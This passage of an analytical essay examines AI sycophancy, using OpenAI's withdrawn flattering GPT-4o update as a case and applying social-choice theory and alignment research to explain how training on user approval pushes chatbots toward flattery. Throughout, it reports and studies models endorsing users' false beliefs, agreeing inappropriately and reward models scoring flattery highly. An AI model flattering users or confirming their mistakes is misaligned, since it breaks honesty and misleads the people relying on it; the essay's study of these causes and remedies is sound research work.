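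Much of this is right. Nobody seems to have wanted HH to flatter people as much as it did, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The changes combined in an unexpected way. There may also have been a further error, since Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update first went out with a system message that had unintended effects. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the update as a case where a model did not.

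But a mistake can also be a value choice, since people often misjudge how much of one good thing to give up for another. The surprise about the rewards explains why HH was sycophantic, but not why OpenAI released it after its own testers had expressed doubts. By then the company had conflicting evidence and had to decide how much reassurance it needed before release.

Rudner's point about scientists applies here too, since how confident OpenAI needed to be in HH depended on how bad it thought a mistaken launch would be. Perhaps it thought a mistake would do fairly little harm because it could reverse an update in a day. That would be reasonable for many updates, but it is still a judgement about how much harm to users is acceptable. The judgement may also have rested on a factual error, because OpenAI later wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people had come to use ChatGPT for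 deeply personal advice.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had already identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The exact strength of the effect was harder to predict. Still, a developer is excused only for results that no reasonable test would have revealed, and a test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem in HH. By that standard, the launch was OpenAI's value choice, and OpenAI is not wholly excused even for the unlucky combination of rewards.

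The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy is a "user-level" rule, which means that users may override it. In explaining its rule against lying, which has the same status, OpenAI wrote that explicit instructions can override such a rule but implicit ones cannot. A defender of neutrality might argue that users overrode the sycophancy rule with their thumbs-ups. But a user who clicks a thumbs-up has only reacted to a reply. Unlike someone who asks for nothing but praise, she hasn't given an instruction, and certainly not one to flatter other people.

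### Stated values and actual priorities

A company's stated values can differ from its priorities even when it is sincere. Its stated values are the qualities it says its product should have, while its priorities determine what it gives up when it can't have everything. In the Model Spec, OpenAI instructed its models to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". Its engineers then added a reward for pleasing users in the moment. A rule like the Model Spec's has little effect on which model gets released if no test checks for it, and OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to back them up.

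We have to infer a developer's priorities from its decisions, which is as fallible as inferring the borrower's wishes from her thumbs-up. If the people who approved HH believed it was candid enough, its launch doesn't show that OpenAI cared more about popularity than candour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics "won out over vibes", which seems a fair description of the decision, but a single choice under uncertainty is weak evidence of what a company values most.

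The rules about blocking a launch are better evidence, because OpenAI had them in place before anyone had to decide about HH. A company that lets one kind of failure block a launch and doesn't test for another has ranked them, whether or not it meant to. OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it was already tracking.

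Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for OpenAI's return to GG, because Altman had already publicly acknowledged that recent versions were too sycophantic. OpenAI accepted some sycophancy to keep better mathematics and coding. That may have been right, since people who relied on ChatGPT for that work would have lost something valuable. But OpenAI made the choice for them, and also for people who never used ChatGPT for mathematics and mainly wanted sound advice.

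### What OpenAI has changed since

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to change several of these decisions. It would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to treat personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. This last promise reverses the earlier priorities, under which good A/B results outweighed concerns about behaviour and HH was released. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim of neutrality, because a company that will hold back a model its users like must be applying some standard other than user approval.

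The company has acted on much of this. In August 2025 it made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gives OpenAI's own measurements. In tests designed to provoke sycophancy, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

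OpenAI has also begun to test its models against its stated values more systematically. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI announces smaller changes too, such as an August revision of the Model Spec that clarified, among other things, how a model should handle false premises like the borrower's belief about her interest rate (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The promise about blocking launches is harder to check, because outsiders see the models a company releases but rarely learn about those it holds back.

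The commercial reasons for following users' reactions remain strong. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. OpenAI's earlier shift towards such feedback had increased daily use, a rise that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

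Altman thought that OpenAI had by then mitigated the worst effects of this approach, and the figures for GPT-5 partly support that view. A thumbs-up is useful information, and a developer with good tests for flattery can rely on it more safely than one with none. But the memo shows that the company's leaders could still choose to give user feedback more weight, in this case because Google was catching up.

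OpenAI's stated values have also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the latest version on two opposite failures. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" lets people down in situations they did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. OpenAI wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked, for instance before she sends an angry email, and then let her decide. This gives approval a much smaller role than it had in the launch of HH, but it will affect users only if OpenAI's rewards and launch decisions follow it.

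OpenAI now lets users make some decisions more directly. They can choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". Fortune (2026) reports that the newer models also let them adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, after some users said they preferred GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI still decides which options to offer and which is the default. On tone, however, these settings come closer to what the neutrality claim describes than training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does, because a user who selects "friendly" changes only her own chatbot, whereas her thumbs-up may help to change everyone's.

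## Does adding up everyone's preferences avoid taking sides?

Personality settings cover only what a developer has thought to make adjustable. Most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from one model that serves people who disagree, so a developer that wants to follow its users' preferences has to combine their reactions into one set of scores.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary chatbot. Truthfulness was the only quality that more than a quarter of them requested, and the 49% who did meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40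 words each, so the figures reflect what came to mind first. Even so, their answers make it unlikely that everyone wants the same chatbot.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training treats conflicting votes as noisy observations of one shared truth. That is sensible when people are checking a sum. When they want different things, training on their votes is more like holding an election, which needs an aggregation rule to turn many people's preferences into one ranking. Social choice theory is the study of such rules.

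### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 100 users compare a flattering answer with a candid one. Sixty mildly prefer the flattering answer and would each gain 1 unit of benefit from it. The other 40 strongly prefer the candid answer and would each gain 5 units from it. The flattering answer would win a majority vote by 60 to 40, but the candid answer would produce more total benefit, with 200 units (40 × 5) compared to 60 (60 × 1).

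Both rules treat users equally. Majority voting gives each person one vote, and maximizing total benefit gives each unit of benefit the same weight, whoever receives it. A developer that has promised only to treat everyone alike could use either, so the promise doesn't determine which answer to train towards.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved a theorem about voting rules that use only which of two options each person prefers, not how much they prefer it. Majority voting is the only such rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never moves the result away from an option because someone switches to it, and lets one extra vote break a tie. A defender of neutrality might cite this theorem, but accepting its restriction means deciding that the strength of the 40 users' preference does not count.

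There are good reasons to ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. Nobody can observe the 1 and the 5 directly, which was Robbins's worry about comparing people's gains. People would also have a reason to exaggerate if strong feelings counted for more. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

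They also describe a case where ignoring the strength of people's preferences looks wrong. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little reading, but some poorer students lose advice they needed to work out how to afford college.

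### What Arrow's theorem rules out

With three or more answers, majority voting may not produce a ranking. Suppose a third of users rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into one ranking for the group, and asked for four things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out:

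1. The rule works whatever coherent rankings people have.
2. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
3. No single person's preferences always determine the group's.
4. The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Each condition looks reasonable, but Arrow proved that no rule meets all four when there are at least three options.

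The theorem shows that a developer that combines rankings has to give up at least one of the conditions, and the rankings alone do not determine which one. It does not show that all rules are equally bad or that a developer cannot follow its users. It also does not cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences, such as choosing the option with the greatest total benefit. Some economists would willingly give up the fourth condition. Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that this condition is unjustifiably strong and that the impossibility disappears once the condition is suitably modified.

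Training a chatbot also differs from an election. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technical name for this kind of training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such results as suggestive but not decisive. The more cautious reading seems right, because a developer sees scattered votes on pairs of answers instead of full rankings, and its model can give different answers to the same question instead of always giving the winner.

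However, training can violate even the second condition, which is the hardest to object to. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that several simple kinds of reward model, including small neural networks, can be fitted to votes that all prefer A to B and still score B higher. A simple reward model can't match every vote, so it may get a small, undisputed difference wrong to fit larger ones. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under idealised conditions, a developer can prevent this by choosing which comparisons to collect, at least for the simplest kind of reward model.

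### How a third answer changes the winner

Now suppose that users also see an evasive answer. Fifty-five of them rank the answers flattering, candid, evasive, and the other 45 rank them candid, evasive, flattering. The flattering answer beats each of the others 55 to 45 in a head-to-head vote.

The Borda count gives a different result. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her last.

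| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| Flattering | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Evasive | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Candour wins. But if the developer removes the evasive answer, each voter has only 1 point to give, and flattery wins by 55 to 45. No user has changed their mind about flattery or candour, and all 100 ranked the evasive answer below the candid one. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's fourth condition, and a developer who uses it can decide the winner by choosing which answers to compare.

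Reward models have the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when ordinary preference learning pools votes from people with different preferences, it ranks responses by Borda count, which here means each response's average share of the vote against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited votes, spread evenly over all pairs of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

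The reason lies in how fitting works. If a reward model predicts fewer wins for a response than it actually received, raising its score improves the fit, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score does. The fit is best when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here *r* is a response's score, and the sums run over all the other responses. The totals have to match even if the individual pairs don't. In the example, the candid answer wins 45% of votes against flattery and 100% against evasion, for a total of 1.45. The flattering answer wins 55% against each rival, for a total of 1.10. Solving the equations gives the candid answer a score about 0.53 higher than the flattering one, so the reward model predicts that 63% of users would choose the candid answer over the flattering one,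 when only 45% did.

The third answer could be a clumsier wording of the candid answer instead of an evasive one. If it took the same place in everyone's ranking, the totals would be the same. Halpern and colleagues note that language models naturally generate many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number that end up in the training data depends partly on chance in sampling. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-copies can substantially change what a standard reward model learns, and proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

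Data preparation can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority verdict before fitting the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Here flattery wins two contests, candour one and evasion none, so a step that an engineer might describe as removing noise changes the winner from candour to flattery. The number of raters can matter too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow the majority when a single person judges each comparison.

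The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which is a reasonable aim for a product with millions of users. Critics say it rewards bland answers. It also gives voters a reason to lie. If the 55 users who like flattery pretended to prefer evasion to candour, flattery would win with 110 points, against 100 for evasion and 90 for candour.

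### How much benefit votes can miss

A developer might accept that it needs a rule and choose the one that gives users the most benefit on average. It would then need to learn from votes how much people care. Votes carry some of this information because people who barely care vote less consistently, but they carry less of it when everyone votes more reliably for what they prefer. In the first example, suppose users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their gains of 1 and 5 as the score gaps. About 73% of the mild majority and almost none of the strong minority would then vote for flattery, so candour would win by about 56 votes to 44. If everyone chose twice as sharply, so that the same gains produced gaps of 2 and 10, flattery would win by about 53 to 47.

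Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much benefit users can lose this way. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any model could provide to the average benefit the trained model provides. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of what was possible.

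Let *s* stand for how sharply users choose, so that someone who would get the full benefit from one answer and none from another picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If each user votes once and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

When *s* is 2, such a user picks the better answer 88% of the time and the limit is about 1.31. When *s* is 5, she picks it 99% of the time and the limit is about 2.53, so users may get only 39% of the possible benefit. Collecting votes from more people doesn't help. In the proof, a few people care enormously about one answer while everyone else slightly prefers the others, balanced so that every head-to-head vote is a tie, and the votes therefore don't show which answer matters so much.

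When *s* is large, the distortion of ordinary RLHF can be at least about twice this limit, even without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with *s* if the answers that users compared differ greatly from those the model tends to give. An alternative called Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, and it achieves the best possible guarantee.

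These are worst cases, and a real group of users may lose much less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers correctly by average benefit if users' individual benefits vary around the average in the same way for every answer. That might be roughly true of two layouts for a recipe, but it is less likely for flattery and candour, since some people care about the difference far more than others.

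Average benefit is also only one possible target. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) favours aligning a model with each view in proportion to the share of people who hold it. In the first example, that could mean giving the candid answer 40% of the time. Someone who cared most about the worst-off users might reject both targets.

### Who gets a vote

A developer must also decide whose preferences to count. Baum (2020) calls this the question of standing and separates it from how to measure people's views and how to combine them.

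*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on pooled judgements from an unrepresentative group of paid raters does not serve society's preferences. Using customers' ratings instead changes who is overrepresented. If every rating counts equally, someone who gives 50 ratings has as much influence as 50 people who give one each. People who never rate anything have no influence, and people who disliked the chatbot enough to leave no longer give ratings.

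This imbalance can grow. A chatbot that suits its heaviest users may attract still more use and feedback from them, while others stop using it. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives a simple model in which a 10% initial advantage for one group becomes 40% after 15 rounds of training. A developer could count each person once instead, but then someone who tried the chatbot for a minute would count as much as someone who relies on it at work. There are arguments for both methods, and the developer can't tell from the clicks which is fairer.

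Some of the people a chatbot affects never use it. Suppose a man asks whether he is right to push his sister out of the family business. The chatbot tells him that he is, and he clicks thumbs-up. His sister may suffer most of the harm, but she can't rate the reply. Even if she uses the same chatbot, she can rate only her own conversations.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to increase engagement on a social network and learns that it is also increasing political polarisation. If he is dismayed, the system has failed by his own standards. If he doesn't mind and carries on, it has achieved his goal but failed at social alignment.

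Economists call such effects on other people externalities. Korinek and Balwit don't propose eliminating them all, since a useful system may be worth some harm to outsiders, but they want someone to weigh that harm. A developer could reply that the law should do this, as it does for most products. That is a fair answer for harms the law covers, but it won't help the sister much, because bad advice about a family quarrel is rarely illegal. Improving how the developer adds up its users' votes wouldn't make her preferences count either.

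### Personalisation and public deliberation

One reply is that a developer doesn't need a common ranking, because it can give different people different answers. In the first example, giving the 60 users flattery and the 40 users candour produces 60 + 200 = 260 units of benefit, more than either answer would alone. Similarly, the assistant could mention Pell Grants only to the applicants who need to hear about them.

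Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that tailors answers to groups of users, including overlapping groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated vote per person. For the group that each method served worst, average distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with the new method.

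Personalisation works best when a developer knows what distinguishes its users. Brodkey and colleagues' method requires the developer to name the groups in advance, and if group membership is a poor guide to what people prefer, the worst-case loss remains as large as before. An assistant that doesn't know which applicants have low incomes can't single them out for advice about grants. Personalisation also doesn't give the sister a say, and it may give more flattery to a user who likes it.

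Another reply is to let the public choose the rule. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue for more open and participatory ways of governing AI, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes using social choice theory to decide which people should give input, what they should be asked and how to combine their answers. Deliberation has an advantage over counting clicks because participants can examine the rule itself. They could learn that an evasive answer nobody wants can change which answer wins, and hear from people like the sister.

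Someone would still have to decide who takes part in the deliberation and what counts as agreement, as with the norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't make deliberation pointless. People who disagree about flattery might agree on a rule for settling such disagreements, especially if they don't know whether they will be in the majority next time. They could also agree to use different rules for medical advice and for jokes.

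Korinek and Balwit suggest that AI systems should follow the rankings that nearly everyone agrees on, such as that saving lives is good, even though these leave many choices open. Where people disagree, society can sometimes let individuals and companies choose freely, and otherwise needs political institutions to resolve the conflict. Perhaps nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot should correct the borrower's arithmetic, even if they disagreed about how warmly it should do so.

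## Why does training on approval tend towards flattery?

OpenAI's use of thumbs-ups as a reward seems to have helped push GPT-4o towards flattery. This is surprising if nearly everyone wants a chatbot to correct a borrower's arithmetic, because training on people's approval should then produce one that does. Researchers understand fairly well how training can turn a small preference for agreement into a large one, but they disagree about how strong that preference is in people's votes to begin with.

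### How a mild preference grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens if training solves the standard objective exactly, striking the best balance between a high score and staying close to the starting model. The trained model then gives response *y* to prompt *x* with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here π_base(*y* | *x*) is the starting model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that response, β is the optimisation strength, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, the trained model can give only the responses that the starting model could have given, but high-scoring ones become more common, by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

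Suppose the starting model confirms the borrower's mistake in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Voters comparing the two kinds of reply prefer the confirming one 60% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that all confirming replies get one score and all corrections get another. The gap between the scores is then ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of a confirming reply by 1.5 to the power β. Those odds start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

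| β | Odds multiplied by | Replies that confirm the mistake | The same, if voters preferred the correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% | 0.7% |

At β = 10 the chatbot confirms the mistake almost every time, although 40% of the votes went to the correction. The last column shows that strong training exaggerates whatever preference is in the scores, so it favours flattery only when flattery scores higher.

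The general condition doesn't require all agreeing replies to score alike. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of agreement on a prompt by

$$\frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(A(x,y),\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right)$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that among the replies the starting model would give, the agreeing ones tend to have larger weights. In the loan example at β = 1, we can give a correction a weight of 1 and a confirming reply a weight of 1.5. The covariance is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, and dividing by *Z* = 1.15 gives the nine-point rise in the table.

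Because of the product 0.3 × 0.7, training has little effect on a model that hardly ever agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge. This protection weakens as β increases. If the starting model confirmed the mistake only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise the figure to just 1.5%, but β = 10 would raise it to 37%.

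### Why counting votes is not enough

When β is small, training increases flattery only if agreeing replies have a higher average score than corrections, and they can win most comparisons without meeting that condition because scores depend on the odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies still win 54% of all comparisons. But relative to the correction, each of the milder replies scores +0.41 and the fawning one scores −4.6, so the average is about −0.09, and training with a small β would make the model slightly less likely to agree.

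When β is large, rare replies with very high scores can make up most of a model's output. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1. Of every 100 corrections, 99 score 0 and the other, which is unusually clear and kind, scores 3. If the model starts at 30% agreement, β = 1 raises this to 49%, but β = 5 cuts it to 0.2% because the model learns to give the excellent correction nearly every time. The rare high-scoring reply could equally be an unusually skilful piece of flattery. A developer therefore can't tell from a vote count alone which way its model will move, and has to test the model.

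Shapira and colleagues ran such tests on three public reward models that other teams had trained on human comparisons. In each factual question, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. The researchers generated 128 replies per question, telling the model to agree with the user in half of them and to stick to the facts in the other half. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the factual replies scored higher on the rest.

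The lean also predicted how optimisation would affect sycophancy. The team generated several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N, in which a larger N means stronger optimisation. A larger N made the chosen reply more sycophantic where the scores leaned towards agreement, and less sycophantic where they leaned towards correction. These results support the mechanism better than the figure of 30 to 40%. The agreeing replies may have scored well partly because they sounded encouraging or confident, which the experiment did not control for, and the figure may differ for the larger, private reward models that companies often use.

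Reward models also vary widely in how much they favour agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. The rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the reward model and the set of questions. Two developers using the same training method could therefore produce models that flatter users to very different degrees.

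### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the rest of the reward alone. On prompts where the user has a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every reply that endorses it. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(β*r*) among the starting model's agreeing replies and *m*₀ is the average among its corrections. In the loan example the ratio is 1.5 to the power β, so the penalty is ln 1.5. This cancels the score gap, and the model goes on confirming the mistake in 30% of its replies. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalised one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what people liked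 for other reasons.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar one. The difficult part is detecting agreement. A reply can endorse a belief by leaving things out, and a model under strong training may learn phrasings that the detector misses. *One Bias After Another* reports uneven results from another remedy, which removed the part of a reward model's internal activity associated with agreeing with users. The rate of giving in fell from 36.5% to 16% for one reward model on one set of questions, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another on different questions.

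The penalty would also need a list of prompts in which the user is wrong, and votes can't supply that list. Aiming for no more agreement than before is another choice. That target is mathematically convenient, but nobody would consider a chatbot ideal if it were wrong about interest rates 30% of the time.

### Do people vote for flattery?

The best-known early evidence that people favour replies that match their beliefs came from Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between two replies. The paper used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed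 a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

Optimising replies for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy: deferring to a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to tailor its feedback to whether users said they liked a text. Some sycophancy was present beforehand, so earlier training had probably contributed.

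The team also wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher when it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because each false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so some of their votes for false replies probably came from being fooled rather than from wanting to be flattered.

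*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October 2026, further weakens the simple explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out that agreement is often correct, so they had an AI judge assess whether each user's claim was valid and then rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The judge matched human labellers about 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

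They applied this judge to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare replies on an open website. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries choose among four replies. The margins below are in percentage points, and a positive margin means the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one.

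| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable reply, but much of that preference was for justified agreement. Preferred replies were also less likely to wrongly dispute a valid claim, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena. The results for invalid moral claims are harder to excuse. For instance, when a user's view of a quarrel was unsound, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the reply that agreed with it, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the one that didn't.

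The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found a modest lean towards agreement in HH-RLHF, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that people also reward truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the lean depends heavily on the dataset and on whether the user is right.

### How much does a two-point margin matter?

The small margins for inappropriate agreement may still cause trouble. They are small partly because most pairs were ties, with both replies acceptable or both too agreeable, and only pairs that differ can train a reward model to favour one kind of reply over the other. In Chatbot Arena, exactly one reply was inappropriately agreeable in about 20% of pairs, and it won 55% of those. In Community Alignment, the inappropriately agreeable reply won just over 50% of such pairs.

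In the loan example, if the model starts at 30% agreement and β is 10, a 55% win rate leads to agreement in about 78% of replies, while Community Alignment's figure leads to about 33%. A five-point difference between the two sets of voters therefore produces a 45-point difference between the two chatbots.

This calculation shows only what is possible. The agreeable reply may have won for another reason, such as being better written, since the two replies in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the votes but did not train a model on them, so nobody has shown that the difference would persist after training. Still, a developer should check what strong optimisation does to a small margin before dismissing it.

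Rewarding agreement when users are right can also lead a model to agree when they are wrong. If users are usually right, replies that agree with them will usually be good, and a reward model fitted to the votes may learn that agreement itself is good. It would then favor agreement even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the mix of valid and invalid claims before training and reweighting the data where correction is needed.

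### Flattery that nobody voted for

Flattery can come from rubrics as well as from people's votes. A rubric is a written list of criteria, which some developers have an AI judge use to score replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

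They then trained a small language model on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of replies, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown during training, from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The effect is modest, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of replies, so emphasising the values added only about two points.

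Even a rule against flattery may not stop an AI judge from preferring it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that Google's Gemma made when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight. Each behaviour has its own visible weight in this kind of reward model, so a developer can notice the problem and require the weight to be zero or negative.

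The largest effect in the Meta study arose after training, from the short user profile that many chatbots receive along with a question. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were adapting to the particular person. The effect on real users is probably smaller, because the profiles were synthetic and stated people's preferences unusually clearly. The study doesn't establish why the models adapted so readily, but earlier training on approval may be part of the reason.

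Making a chatbot warmer can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, and told it to keep the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without votes or a reward model. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate averaged 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

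To test whether any retraining on this data would have done damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to cause errors, though fewer and less consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and error may come from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from earlier training on votes that favoured kindness over accuracy. They don't claim that every method of making a model warmer would make it less accurate, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

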